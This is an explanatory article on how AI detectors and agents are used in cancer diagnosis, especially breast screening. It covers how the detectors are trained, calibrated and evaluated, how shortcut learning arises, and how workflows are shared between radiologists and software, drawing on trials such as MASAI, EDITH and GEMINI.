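# AI in cancer diagnosis and treatment planning: how it works and how doctors supervise it

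## What the systems do and where doctors come in

Artificial intelligence (AI) in cancer care is software that looks for tumours in medical images, or that reads a patient's record and proposes a diagnosis or treatment. Radiology departments already use image-reading software in routine care. Software that works from patient records is newer, and researchers are still testing most of it. A doctor normally decides what happens to the patient, and much of the difficulty is arranging the work so that the doctor notices when the software is wrong.

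The image-reading software is a detector, a model trained on labelled images to score how likely a scan or tissue slide is to show a tumour. Many detectors also mark where the tumour may be. The manufacturer or the hospital sets a threshold, the score above which a result counts as suspicious. A detector does only this one job on a single examination, and cannot send the patient for an ultrasound or look up an operation from last year.

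An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing its own next step. It might search a record for an old pathology report, call a detector to score a scan, order a missing test and return to the record before making a proposal. A doctor can check a detector's mark by looking at that spot on the image. Checking an agent takes more work because its proposal depends on a series of choices, including which documents not to open.

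### From mammogram to treatment

Breast screening in England is a well-documented example. The National Health Service (NHS) offers women between 50 and 70 a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, every three years. In 2024/25 the programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). That is 9 cancers per 1,000 women, so the people who read the images spend nearly all their time on healthy breasts.

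When a 55-year-old woman with no symptoms attends breast screening, a mammographer takes two images of each breast. Two radiologists, or other specialists with equivalent training, then assess the images. This is called double reading, and the service has a procedure for settling disagreements. If the readers find nothing suspicious, she receives a normal result within two weeks, under the official *Breast screening pathway requirements*. Software has more possible roles at this stage than at any other on the pathway. It can mark suspicious areas, put urgent cases first or replace one of the two readers. The human readers still decide whether to call her back.

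A recall means calling a screened person back for further tests. The clinic should offer our patient an appointment within three weeks of her mammogram. There she meets a team led by a "responsible assessor", who is an experienced breast radiologist, consultant radiographer or breast clinician. The *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* describes this role. The team takes more images, examines her and, if something still looks wrong, removes a little tissue with a needle (a biopsy). The responsible assessor can ask for any further investigation and must sign off each case. If nobody has taken a biopsy, a second responsible assessor should review the case before sign-off, as an extra check against a mistaken all-clear.

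Software also helps clinics in smaller ways. For example, some three-dimensional mammography systems use algorithms to merge many thin image slices into fewer thick ones, so there are fewer images to read. Under the guidance, the human reader is still responsible for reviewing all the images before reaching a conclusion.

A pathologist then examines the tissue and reports whether it contains cancer and, if so, whether the cancer is invasive and what type and grade it is. Detectors for digital slides can point the pathologist to suspicious regions. Developers also often use the pathologist's report as the reference standard, the evidence they treat as the truth when they train or test a detector.

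Every needle biopsy goes to a tumour board (called a multidisciplinary team meeting in British hospitals), where specialists from different disciplines must agree on a recommendation for the patient and record it in one place. AI agents may help by gathering the patient's record, the guidelines and the relevant trials and proposing options. A clinician and a specialist nurse give the patient her result, in person if it is cancer, and refer her to a hospital team for treatment. That team proposes the treatment, and she decides whether to accept it.

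Screening can also miss a cancer without anyone noticing at the time. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI screening tools comparative tables* explains that some of these tumours were already present on the earlier mammogram, while others grew afterwards. The English programme requires radiologists to review the earlier images in each case.

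### How to read the numbers

Comparisons of software with doctors commonly use four measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. The interval cancer rate is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, usually per 1,000 women screened.

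MASAI, a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, provides realistic values for sensitivity and specificity. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 73.8% for standard double reading and 80.5% for reading with AI support, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with double reading and 1.55 with AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. Trials of this kind generally count interval cancers as misses when calculating sensitivity, so the misses include some tumours that nobody could have seen on the day of screening.

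Even with a specificity of 98.5%, screening produces more false alarms than detected cancers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. Double reading with the values above flags 74 of them and misses 26. It also flags about 149 of the 9,900 healthy women. This means that 74 of the 223 flagged women have cancer, a positive predictive value of about one in three. If only 50 of the 10,000 women had cancer, the positive predictive value would fall to about one in five with no change in the readers' skill.

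The English programme falls between those two figures. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reports that it referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023/24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, or 24%. About three in four recalled women therefore had an anxious wait but no cancer. Lowering a detector's threshold would catch more tumours but also recall more women without cancer, while raising it would reduce both.

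### What hospitals use in late 2026

Detectors are in everyday use, but not everywhere. Azadeh Elmi of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues surveyed 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging and found that 47% had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so the share across all clinics could be lower. About 35% of users reported fewer recalls, while 59% of non-users expected that benefit. The survey recorded impressions rather than counting patients, but the results fit Elmi's view that radiologists use the software as an aid and rely on their own judgement to characterise what they see.

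The same technology is still being tested in British breast screening. The EDITH trial has started recruiting at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 sites. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the screening programme currently needs two specialists for each examination, and the trial will test whether one specialist assisted by AI is enough for most images.

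Agents are further from the clinic. Tae Hyun Hwang of Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built a set of them for cancer treatment. They can, for instance, infer from biopsy data that a tumour probably carries a certain protein and suggest a laboratory test to confirm it. Hwang said in the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* that the technology exists but still has to go through rigorous testing and trials. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI, the family of models these agents belong to, in a regulated way.

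### A scale of independence

"AI-assisted" can describe software that draws a box on an image or software that replaces the person reading it. Regulators and researchers therefore grade systems by how much they do without a human. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on generative AI with four grades: information, information that directs an action, supervised action and autonomous action (summarised in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). Most cancer software sits near the lower end, where finer distinctions are useful, and six levels cover the full range.

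1. Marking findings for a doctor. GI Genius, which the FDA authorised in 2021, highlights possible signs of colon cancer during an examination of the bowel. The doctor performing the examination judges each one.
2. Sorting the worklist. At Kettering General Hospital in England, software analyses chest X-rays so that staff can review the most urgent first, as NDTV reported. The radiology team decides who needs further investigation.
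3. Acting as second reader. In one design for mammography, the detector's result counts as the second reading only if it agrees with the first human reader. If the two disagree, a second human reads the images.
4. Clearing some cases without a human. Software would report clearly normal chest X-rays by itself and pass every doubtful one to a radiologist. Passing a case on in this way is a deferral.
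5. Acting under supervision. The Maestro surgical system moves a camera by itself to keep a chosen instrument in the centre of the picture, while the surgeon operates.
6. Acting alone. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically, and some heart implants detect and correct an abnormal rhythm, with nobody approving each correction.

The examples from surgery, diabetes and heart disease come from *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official. They show that medical devices have long worked fully independently where the task is narrow and the device can measure the result continuously. A system that misses a tumour gets no such feedback, and years may pass before anyone learns of the error.

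Sorting changes the care that people receive, even though a human still reads every image. Maggie Chung of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues used a risk score to pick out 525 of 4,145 screening mammograms and offered those women immediate reading. Of the 100 who accepted, 94 had their images read at once and 26 had further tests the same day, according to HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026). The wait for screening results fell by 99%. Other patients may wait longer as a result. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a simulation in which sorting shortened the average wait for critical chest X-ray findings but could increase the longest wait unless the designers added safeguards.

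The levels also overlap. In one arm of EDITH, the AI labels each mammogram as high or low likelihood before anyone reads it. Two experts check the high group and one checks the low group, so the software's sorting also removes the second reader for women in the low group. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) promises that a human will look at every image, which rules out the fourth level. It also promises that at least two experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This presumably means decisions to recall, since only one expert checks the low group.

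A system's level depends as much on the procedure around it as on the program, so the same detector can have different levels in two hospitals. Staff need to know which arrangement they are working in. Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* compares the problem to cars that companies promote as self-driving even though the driver must stay ready to take over.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper considers both a system's independence and the consequences of relying on a wrong output when assessing risk. A program that only marks images ranks low for independence, but a patient can die if both the program and the doctor miss a cancer.

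### Assurance and oversight

Assurance and oversight can both justify trust in such a system. Assurance is evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Oversight consists of the people who can catch and correct its errors in use, and the powers they need to do so. Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, speaking for EDITH in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, gave an example of each. The team had tested four AI systems for accuracy, which is assurance, and all clinical decisions would stay with NHS staff, whose authority to disregard the software is oversight.

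Test results support only the use that was tested. Evidence that a detector helps two readers does not show that it can replace one of them, and a device for diagnosing adults may be unsuitable for children. Hospitals can gather local evidence through shadow deployment, in which the system runs on live cases but the people giving care do not see its output. EDITH instead begins with a short phase at each centre in which two experts read the mammograms as usual but may also consider the AI result. This lets the team check the set-up and the experts get used to it.

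Oversight requires more than naming a responsible doctor. The responsible assessor in the English clinic sees the patient in person, can order another test and must sign off. A radiologist who receives only a score has much less to work with. Agler warns that a machine's error can take effect before the user can interrupt it, and that clinicians may defer to a system even when it is wrong, known as automation bias.

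The more independently a system works, the less chance a doctor has to catch its mistakes. When software marks an image, a doctor looking at the same image can reject the mark within seconds. When software clears a mammogram that no human sees, the first sign of a mistake may be a cancer found between screenings, up to three years later. Auditors can still find a pattern of such errors and withdraw the system, but too late for the first patients affected. More independent systems therefore need stronger evidence before they are used. However, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before generative AI devices reach the market and rely more on people to monitor them in use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

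## How a tumour detector learns from labelled images

A developer builds a tumour detector from old images and a record of what each patient turned out to have. A training program compares the detector's scores with those records and repeatedly adjusts the detector until images with cancer tend to score higher than images without. Errors in the records therefore end up in the detector, which can also learn accidental differences between the two groups of images, such as the make of the X-ray machine.

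### Collecting the images

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that the company iCAD had trained on around 6 million images from more than 100 sites. The figure comes from an iCAD executive, and the company has not published details of the images. University researchers often rely on public collections, which are smaller and seldom resemble the images taken at a screening clinic. Two of these collections, CMMD and CBIS-DDSM, contain only images of breasts that someone found suspicious enough to biopsy, and the CBIS-DDSM images are scans of old film.

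The developer then divides the patients into three sets. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) used 70% of patients for training, 10% for validation, including choosing the threshold, and 20% for the final test. They put all images of each woman in the same set, because otherwise the detector could have done well on the test by recognising breasts from the training set.

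### What the labels record

A label is the answer a detector is trained to give for an image, and the cheapest kind is a radiologist's opinion. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, examined six public mammography collections, three of which use such labels. In one, KAU-BCMD, three radiologists reviewed a grade of suspicion for the images, and the researchers' copy contained no biopsy results. A detector trained on opinions learns to agree with radiologists, so if they tend to overlook a certain kind of tumour, the detector probably will too.

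An outline also records where the tumour lies. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google detector on the NHS mammograms of 115,973 women. At two of the five screening services, staff drew the outlines with the full patient record open, including later scans and biopsy results. Drawing outlines takes time, and two people rarely draw the same border. The team therefore accepted a mark from the detector if its overlap with the outline was more than a tenth of the area the two covered together. A radiologist visually checked the cases with little overlap.

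A biopsy shows what the sampled tissue is, but the needle can miss the tumour. *Discovery of tumour indicating morphological changes in benign prostate biopsies through AI* describes a model trained on such cases, using benign biopsies from men later diagnosed with prostate cancer. Each man had given 10 to 12 thin samples from fixed positions, which left most of the prostate unexamined. Laboratory tests on the same tissue can also disagree. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* warns that a model may appear wrong about a tumour's genetics only because two laboratory methods measure slightly different things.

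Researchers can fill some of these gaps by following patients over time and labelling an image as cancer if the patient is diagnosed within a set period. As with interval cancers, some of those tumours were not there on the day of the scan.

### Cancers among women who had no biopsy

Radiologists decide who has a biopsy. If they overlook a woman's tumour, she goes home without a biopsy, and a dataset that relies on biopsies alone records her as healthy. Training on that wrong label pushes the detector to give low scores to subtle tumours. If her image is used for testing instead, a correct flag counts as a false alarm.

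Kelly and colleagues followed the women for up to 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screening, and counted 2,001 cancers. Radiologists had found 876 of them at the original screening. Another 336 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings, and 789 were found at the next screening. Without follow-up, the team would have labelled the 1,125 women whose cancers were found later as healthy.

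Measured sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers the reference standard counts. The Google detector had a sensitivity of 91.3% when Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers found at screening, and 54.1% when they counted all 2,001. The first human reader reached 43.7% on the full count. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish study, reports that radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. It concludes that follow-up shorter than 36 months favours the radiologists in a comparison with AI.

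Nobody knows how many of the later tumours were already visible on the screening images. The Google detector flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. In those cases it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact tumour only 58%, so some of its apparent early detections were probably due to chance.

### Training

Most detectors are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which turns the brightness of each pixel into a score between 0 and 1. Training consists of finding weights that make the scores fit the labels. The usual measure of the misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues also used. For one image it is

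L = −[y · ln(p) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

where p is the score and y is the label, 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. Only one half of the formula counts for any given image, because either y or 1 − y is zero. If the image shows cancer, the loss is −ln(p). This is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 4.6 for a score of 0.01. The loss is small when the score is roughly right and very large when it is confidently wrong.

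The program takes a small batch of images, averages their losses and calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the average. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and takes the next batch. The average loss changes with each image's score at a rate proportional to p − y, so an image the network scores badly changes the weights more than one it already scores well.

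Cancer is so rare in screening that this procedure can produce a useless network. If 63 of 10,000 women have cancer, a network that gives every image a score of 0.0063 has an average loss of only 0.04 but cannot distinguish women with cancer from women without it. To prevent this, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues put 20 suspicious images in every batch of 80. They went through the training set up to 30 times, stopped early if results on the validation set no longer improved, and kept the best version.

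### Learning from slides without outlines

Digital images of tissue slides are much larger than mammograms. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, a digital slide can exceed 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, too many for a standard network to process at once. Outlining every tumour by hand would cost too much, but hospitals have a pathologist's report for each case, which gives the diagnosis but not the cancer's location on the slide.

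Multiple-instance learning uses these reports. The software cuts the slide into small squares called patches. A slide of that size yields about 150,000 patches at 256 pixels a side. The individual patches are not labelled. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* explains that a slide is labelled positive if at least one patch contains cancer, and negative if none does.

A network first turns each patch into a list of numbers, h, that describes its appearance. It also gives the patch an attention weight, a, which determines how much the patch counts. The weights for one slide add up to 1, and the description of the whole slide is

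z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

A final step turns z into a score, and training compares the score with the slide's label using the same cross-entropy loss. If 10 of 1,000 patches contain tumour, they would make up 1% of z in a plain average and hardly affect the score, but with attention they can make up nearly all of z.

The network learns which ten patches matter without being shown. Normal glands, fat and blood vessels appear on both positive and negative slides, so scoring them highly would increase the loss on the negative slides. Tumour tissue appears only on positive slides, so after enough examples the attention weights tend to concentrate on it. This works only if the negative slides are free of cancer, so a missed tumour does harm here too.

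The rule also applies to a patient's slides as a group. *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025) describes a detector for frozen sections, which pathologists examine during surgery. Its developers trained it on 3,071 slides from six parts of the body and tested it on 5,867 cases from outside hospitals. They counted a case as positive if at least one of its slides was malignant, because surgeons act on the case as a whole.

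### From a score to a recall

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 63 of whom have cancer, and the detector's threshold gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. These values are close to those for AI support in MASAI. The detector finds about 50 of the cancers and wrongly flags about 149 healthy women, so about 25% of the women it flags have cancer (its positive predictive value).

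In a population with only 20 cancers, the same detector raises almost the same number of false alarms, because nearly everyone is still healthy.

| In 10,000 women | 63 cancers | 20 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 50 | 16 |
| Cancers missed | 13 | 4 |
| False alarms | 149 | 150 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 10% |

In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

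where prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. A real programme with few cancers had even lower values. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists and a detector each found about 1.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations. The detector had a specificity of 93.0%, and only 1.5% of the women it flagged had cancer. For the radiologists, who flagged three times as many women, the figure was 0.5%.

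Now suppose the clinic with 63 cancers lowers the threshold, which increases sensitivity to 90% and reduces specificity to 95%. The detector now finds about 57 cancers and raises 497 false alarms. Each additional cancer it finds comes with about 55 more false alarms, and the positive predictive value falls to 10%.

Swiss data from Blum and colleagues show the effect of raising a detector's threshold. The iCAD detector scores each examination from 0 to 100. On 11,773 examinations from Siemens machines, raising the threshold from 23 to 37 cut the share of flagged women from 23.5% to 12.9%, or by roughly 1,250 women, but the detector found 65 of the 74 cancers instead of 67. The screening programme has to decide whether 1,250 fewer alarms justify missing two more cancers. The team chose 37 with a formula that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which gives a percentage point of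 each equal weight. In this group, one point of sensitivity corresponds to less than one cancer, and one point of specificity to about 117 healthy women.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee that a particular threshold will work well. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a German detector had an AUC of 0.951 on outside data. The researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity on the validation images, but on the outside images its sensitivity was 84.6%, compared with the radiologists' 87.2%, and its specificity was also lower.

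### When a score is not a probability

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 10 of every 100 images with a score of 0.1 show cancer. The usual way of training can make a detector poorly calibrated. When a quarter of the images in each batch are suspicious, the network learns scores that would be right if a quarter of women had something suspicious. If it learned that mix perfectly, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of only about 2% in the clinic with 63 cancers per 10,000 women. The detector could still rank the images very well, but a doctor who read its score as a percentage would greatly overestimate the chance of cancer.

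Kelly and colleagues found that the Google detector's scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease. They set its recall threshold using images from around 2016, then ran the detector in the background at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the detector's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The detector had ranked the images well throughout, with an AUC of 0.98, but the old threshold no longer corresponded to the same share of women.

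### Shortcuts

A network uses whatever lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with disease, which researchers call shortcut learning. Toufah and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training simple models on information that should be useless. In one copy of the KAU-BCMD mammogram collection, a model that received only each image's width and height, and values calculated from them, separated suspicious from normal breasts with an AUC of 1.00, because the two groups had no image size in common. Resizing all the images did not solve the problem. In a public copy of the collection, a few statistics about sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.85.

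Passing such a check does not prove that a collection is sound. One part of CMMD passed the tests for image size and texture, but the serial number in the patient's identifier predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.99. Although a detector never receives that number, the result suggests that benign and malignant cases were added to the collection at different times, and perhaps imaged with different equipment or settings.

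Mixing image collections can create a shortcut. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues first trained a model on ordinary screening images from Newfoundland and Labrador and obtained an AUC of 0.737. They then added cancers from CMMD and CBIS-DDSM to the training set, hoping more examples would help. The AUC on the Canadian test images fell to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity fell from 66% to 53–55%.

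The likely reason is that all the added images showed abnormal breasts, so the model could lower its loss by recognising their source. In a separate test, the same network identified an image's source with an AUC of 0.9998, even though the team had processed all the images identically. The model was weak to begin with, and the team trained only its final layer, so a better design might avoid this problem. Still, the experiment shows that adding cancer images can make a detector worse.

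A detector can learn to treat marks left by doctors as signs of cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a skin cancer model that gave harmless moles higher scores when they had surgical pen marks beside them. Radiologists also place small metal markers on the breast before some mammograms. Public collections rarely record which images contain these markers, according to *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024), so their effect is hard to study.

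Some shortcuts involve real biology. A team at Warwick used more than 8,000 patient samples to examine models that predict a tumour's genetic features from slides. Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability, so a model can learn to recognise the instability and report a BRAF mutation. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at patients with microsatellite instability. For some predictions, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% when using the tumour grade that pathologists already record. The figures come from the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. One of the study's co-authors works for the drug company GSK.

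### New scanners and different patients

A detector can also lose accuracy without any shortcut, because images from a new machine look different. The iCAD detector had learned mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic images. When Blum and colleagues applied the common threshold of 23 to images from a Philips machine, it flagged only 5.0% of women and found 23 of 35 cancers, a sensitivity of 65.7%. A threshold of 16, chosen for that machine, raised sensitivity to 77.1%. Human double reading had reached 94.3% on the same women. The comparison rests on few cancers, and the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which tends to overstate the detector's accuracy. Even so, the team suggests that the software may not be usable with some machines.

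Schurz and colleagues found the opposite effect in Sweden, where all three detectors they tested performed better on Philips images than on GE images. Setting a threshold on GE images and then using it on Philips images increased the false positive rate by 63% to 442%, depending on the detector. Doing the reverse reduced the number of cancers found by 13% to 33%. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a given make of scanner is good or bad for AI in general.

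A detector's results can differ even between two machines from the same manufacturer. At the NHS services, the Google detector recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor.

A detector's performance varies with the patient as well as the machine. The three detectors in Sweden did better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49, and they did worst in the densest breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. When Schurz and colleagues set the threshold using only women in their forties and then applied it to everyone, the false positive rate rose by between 130% and 232%.

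### Results for different groups of women

In ASSURE, the largest American study of this question, Louis, Wakelin and colleagues compared 370,692 breast screening examinations from before AI was introduced with 208,891 from afterwards, at 109 sites in four states (*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, 2026). The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. If it gave an examination a high score and the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast imaging specialist took a second look. This second look took place in 8% of examinations.

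The table gives the results before and after the change. The last column is a calculation from the study's figures.

| Group | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 100 | Cancers per 100 recalls | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 4.6 → 5.6 | 10.6 → 11.1 | 4.4 → 5.0 | 6 |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 4.5 → 5.4 | 10.5 → 11.1 | 4.3 → 4.9 | 6 |
| Hispanic | 3.4 → 4.1 | 10.8 → 11.8 | 3.1 → 3.5 | 14 |
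| White, non-Hispanic | 5.7 → 6.9 | 9.6 → 10.0 | 5.9 → 6.9 | 4 |
| Dense breasts | 5.0 → 6.2 | 13.7 → 14.6 | 3.7 → 4.3 | 8 |
| Non-dense breasts | 4.2 → 5.1 | 7.9 → 8.4 | 5.4 → 6.1 | 6 |

The detection rate rose by between 20% and 23% in every group, and Louis and colleagues describe the benefits as equitable. The number of extra recalls for each extra cancer detected looks less even, at about 14 for Hispanic women and about 4 for white women. Chance could explain much of that gap. The study was too small to compare positive predictive values between groups, and there was no significant difference by race or ethnicity in a statistical model that adjusted for age, breast density and radiologist.

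The study also had too little follow-up to report sensitivity or interval cancers, so it cannot show whether the workflow misses more tumours in one group than in another. Because the study compared two periods rather than randomised groups, other changes may have contributed to the improvement. It also could not separate the effect of the software from that of the second look. Seven of the nine authors are employees or shareholders of DeepHealth, which makes the software, and the other two are consultants to the company. Outside researchers cannot check the data, which DeepHealth treats as its intellectual property.

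Even large studies can include too few people from some groups for a reliable comparison. Kelly and colleagues found no consistent pattern of disadvantage, but their mixed-ethnicity group included only 21 women with cancer. They estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. They also left out most women who had not returned for another screening, because they could not confirm that these women were healthy. Some of these women may have stayed away because of poverty or other difficulties, and the study cannot show how well the detector works for them.

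## Dividing the reading of scans between software and radiologists

A screening service that buys detection software has to decide which scans people will still read and when those readers will see the software's result. Researchers have studied five main arrangements. In the simplest, radiologists see the software's marks while they read. The software can also replace the second reader, or its score can determine whether one or two people read a scan. In another arrangement, the software labels clearly normal scans and raises an alarm if a radiologist clears a highly suspicious one. In the most far-reaching, no one reads the low-risk scans.

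*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pools the results of three trials but advises against using the pooled figure because the trials compared different things.

### Marks shown during reading

Every scan goes to its usual readers, and the software adds marks and often a score. The readers decide whether to recall the woman. This saves no readings, so the benefit has to come from finding tumours that radiologists would otherwise overlook.

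*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an experiment in which AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Reading a case took about two and a half minutes with or without it. AI-STREAM was a larger test in Korea's national screening programme, where one radiologist reads each scan. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

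### Software as the second reader

Here one person and the software read each scan separately. If both clear it, the woman receives a normal result. If they disagree, the scan goes to arbitration, where one or more other readers decide. Some services also arbitrate when both readings are suspicious. Scans that the software cannot process still need a second human reader.

Kelly and colleagues simulated this arrangement with the Google detector by substituting its result for the second reader's past decision. Readings before arbitration fell by 46%, but arbitration readings rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408, because the detector's result differed from the first reader's decision more often than the second reader's had. Arbitration takes longer than an ordinary reading, so readers' total time fell by only 32%. The combination of human and detector found 231 cancers that two human readers had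 missed, and failed to find 40 that they had detected.

That simulation involved no new human decisions, but in a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 real cases from a sample of 50,000 women at two NHS centres. After arbitration, using AI as the second reader was non-inferior to using two human readers in both sensitivity and specificity, meaning it was worse by no more than an agreed margin of 5%. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), two Google employees, report that the arbitrators overruled the detector's correct recalls of 93 women with cancer. Most of those cancers were found between screenings or at the next one.

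The arbitrators may have had good reason to reject some of these flags. In the larger study, the detector often marked the wrong place when it flagged an interval cancer, and an arbitrator who sees a mark on healthy tissue will reasonably dismiss it. Whether or not the rejections were justified, the extra cancers a detector flags can help patients only if arbitrators accept the flags.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a detector on live cases in Aberdeen. Two people read the scans of all 10,889 women in this study, called GEMINI, without seeing the software's result. If they decided against recall but the detector had flagged the scan, human arbitrators looked again. They reviewed 1,345 scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine reading. Most of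 the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds.

An additional reading adds work, so the team also simulated ways to reduce the workload. In one, the detector served as the second reader only when its result matched the first reader's decision not to recall the woman. This would have cut reading by 37% without missing any of the cancers that routine reading found. Combined with the extra review, this approach would have found about one more cancer per 1,000 women than routine reading, with up to 31% fewer readings. The reduction would be 19% if each extra arbitration involved three people instead of one.

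GEMINI tested the extra review on real patients, but the savings were calculated by assuming that radiologists would read the same way if software replaced a colleague. The detector could not read about 10% of the examinations, and the three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not yet available.

### Using the score to choose one reader or two

In MASAI, the Swedish trial, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also supplied marks, which radiologists turned on after looking at the scan without them. The program flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the program produced no score, the scan went to ordinary double reading.

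The radiologists knew the software's risk score for each scan as they read it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that this was deliberate. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. The interval cancer figures below come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the other figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

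| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They did much to keep false alarms down by recalling only 38.9% of the women whom the program had flagged as extra-high risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them.

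The study used one Swedish reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and one AI program. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience. A service with less experienced radiologists might lose more if most of its scans had only one reader.

### Why the trial did not establish a 12% reduction

The widely reported 12% reduction in MASAI comes from the ratio of the two interval cancer rates, which is 0.88. The decrease was not significant, although Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that it was.

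The trial's main question was whether AI support was non-inferior to double reading. Lång and colleagues had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or about one more for every 2,800 women screened, because AI support saves work. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI support passed because 18% is below the 20% limit, but it would have failed with a limit of 10%.

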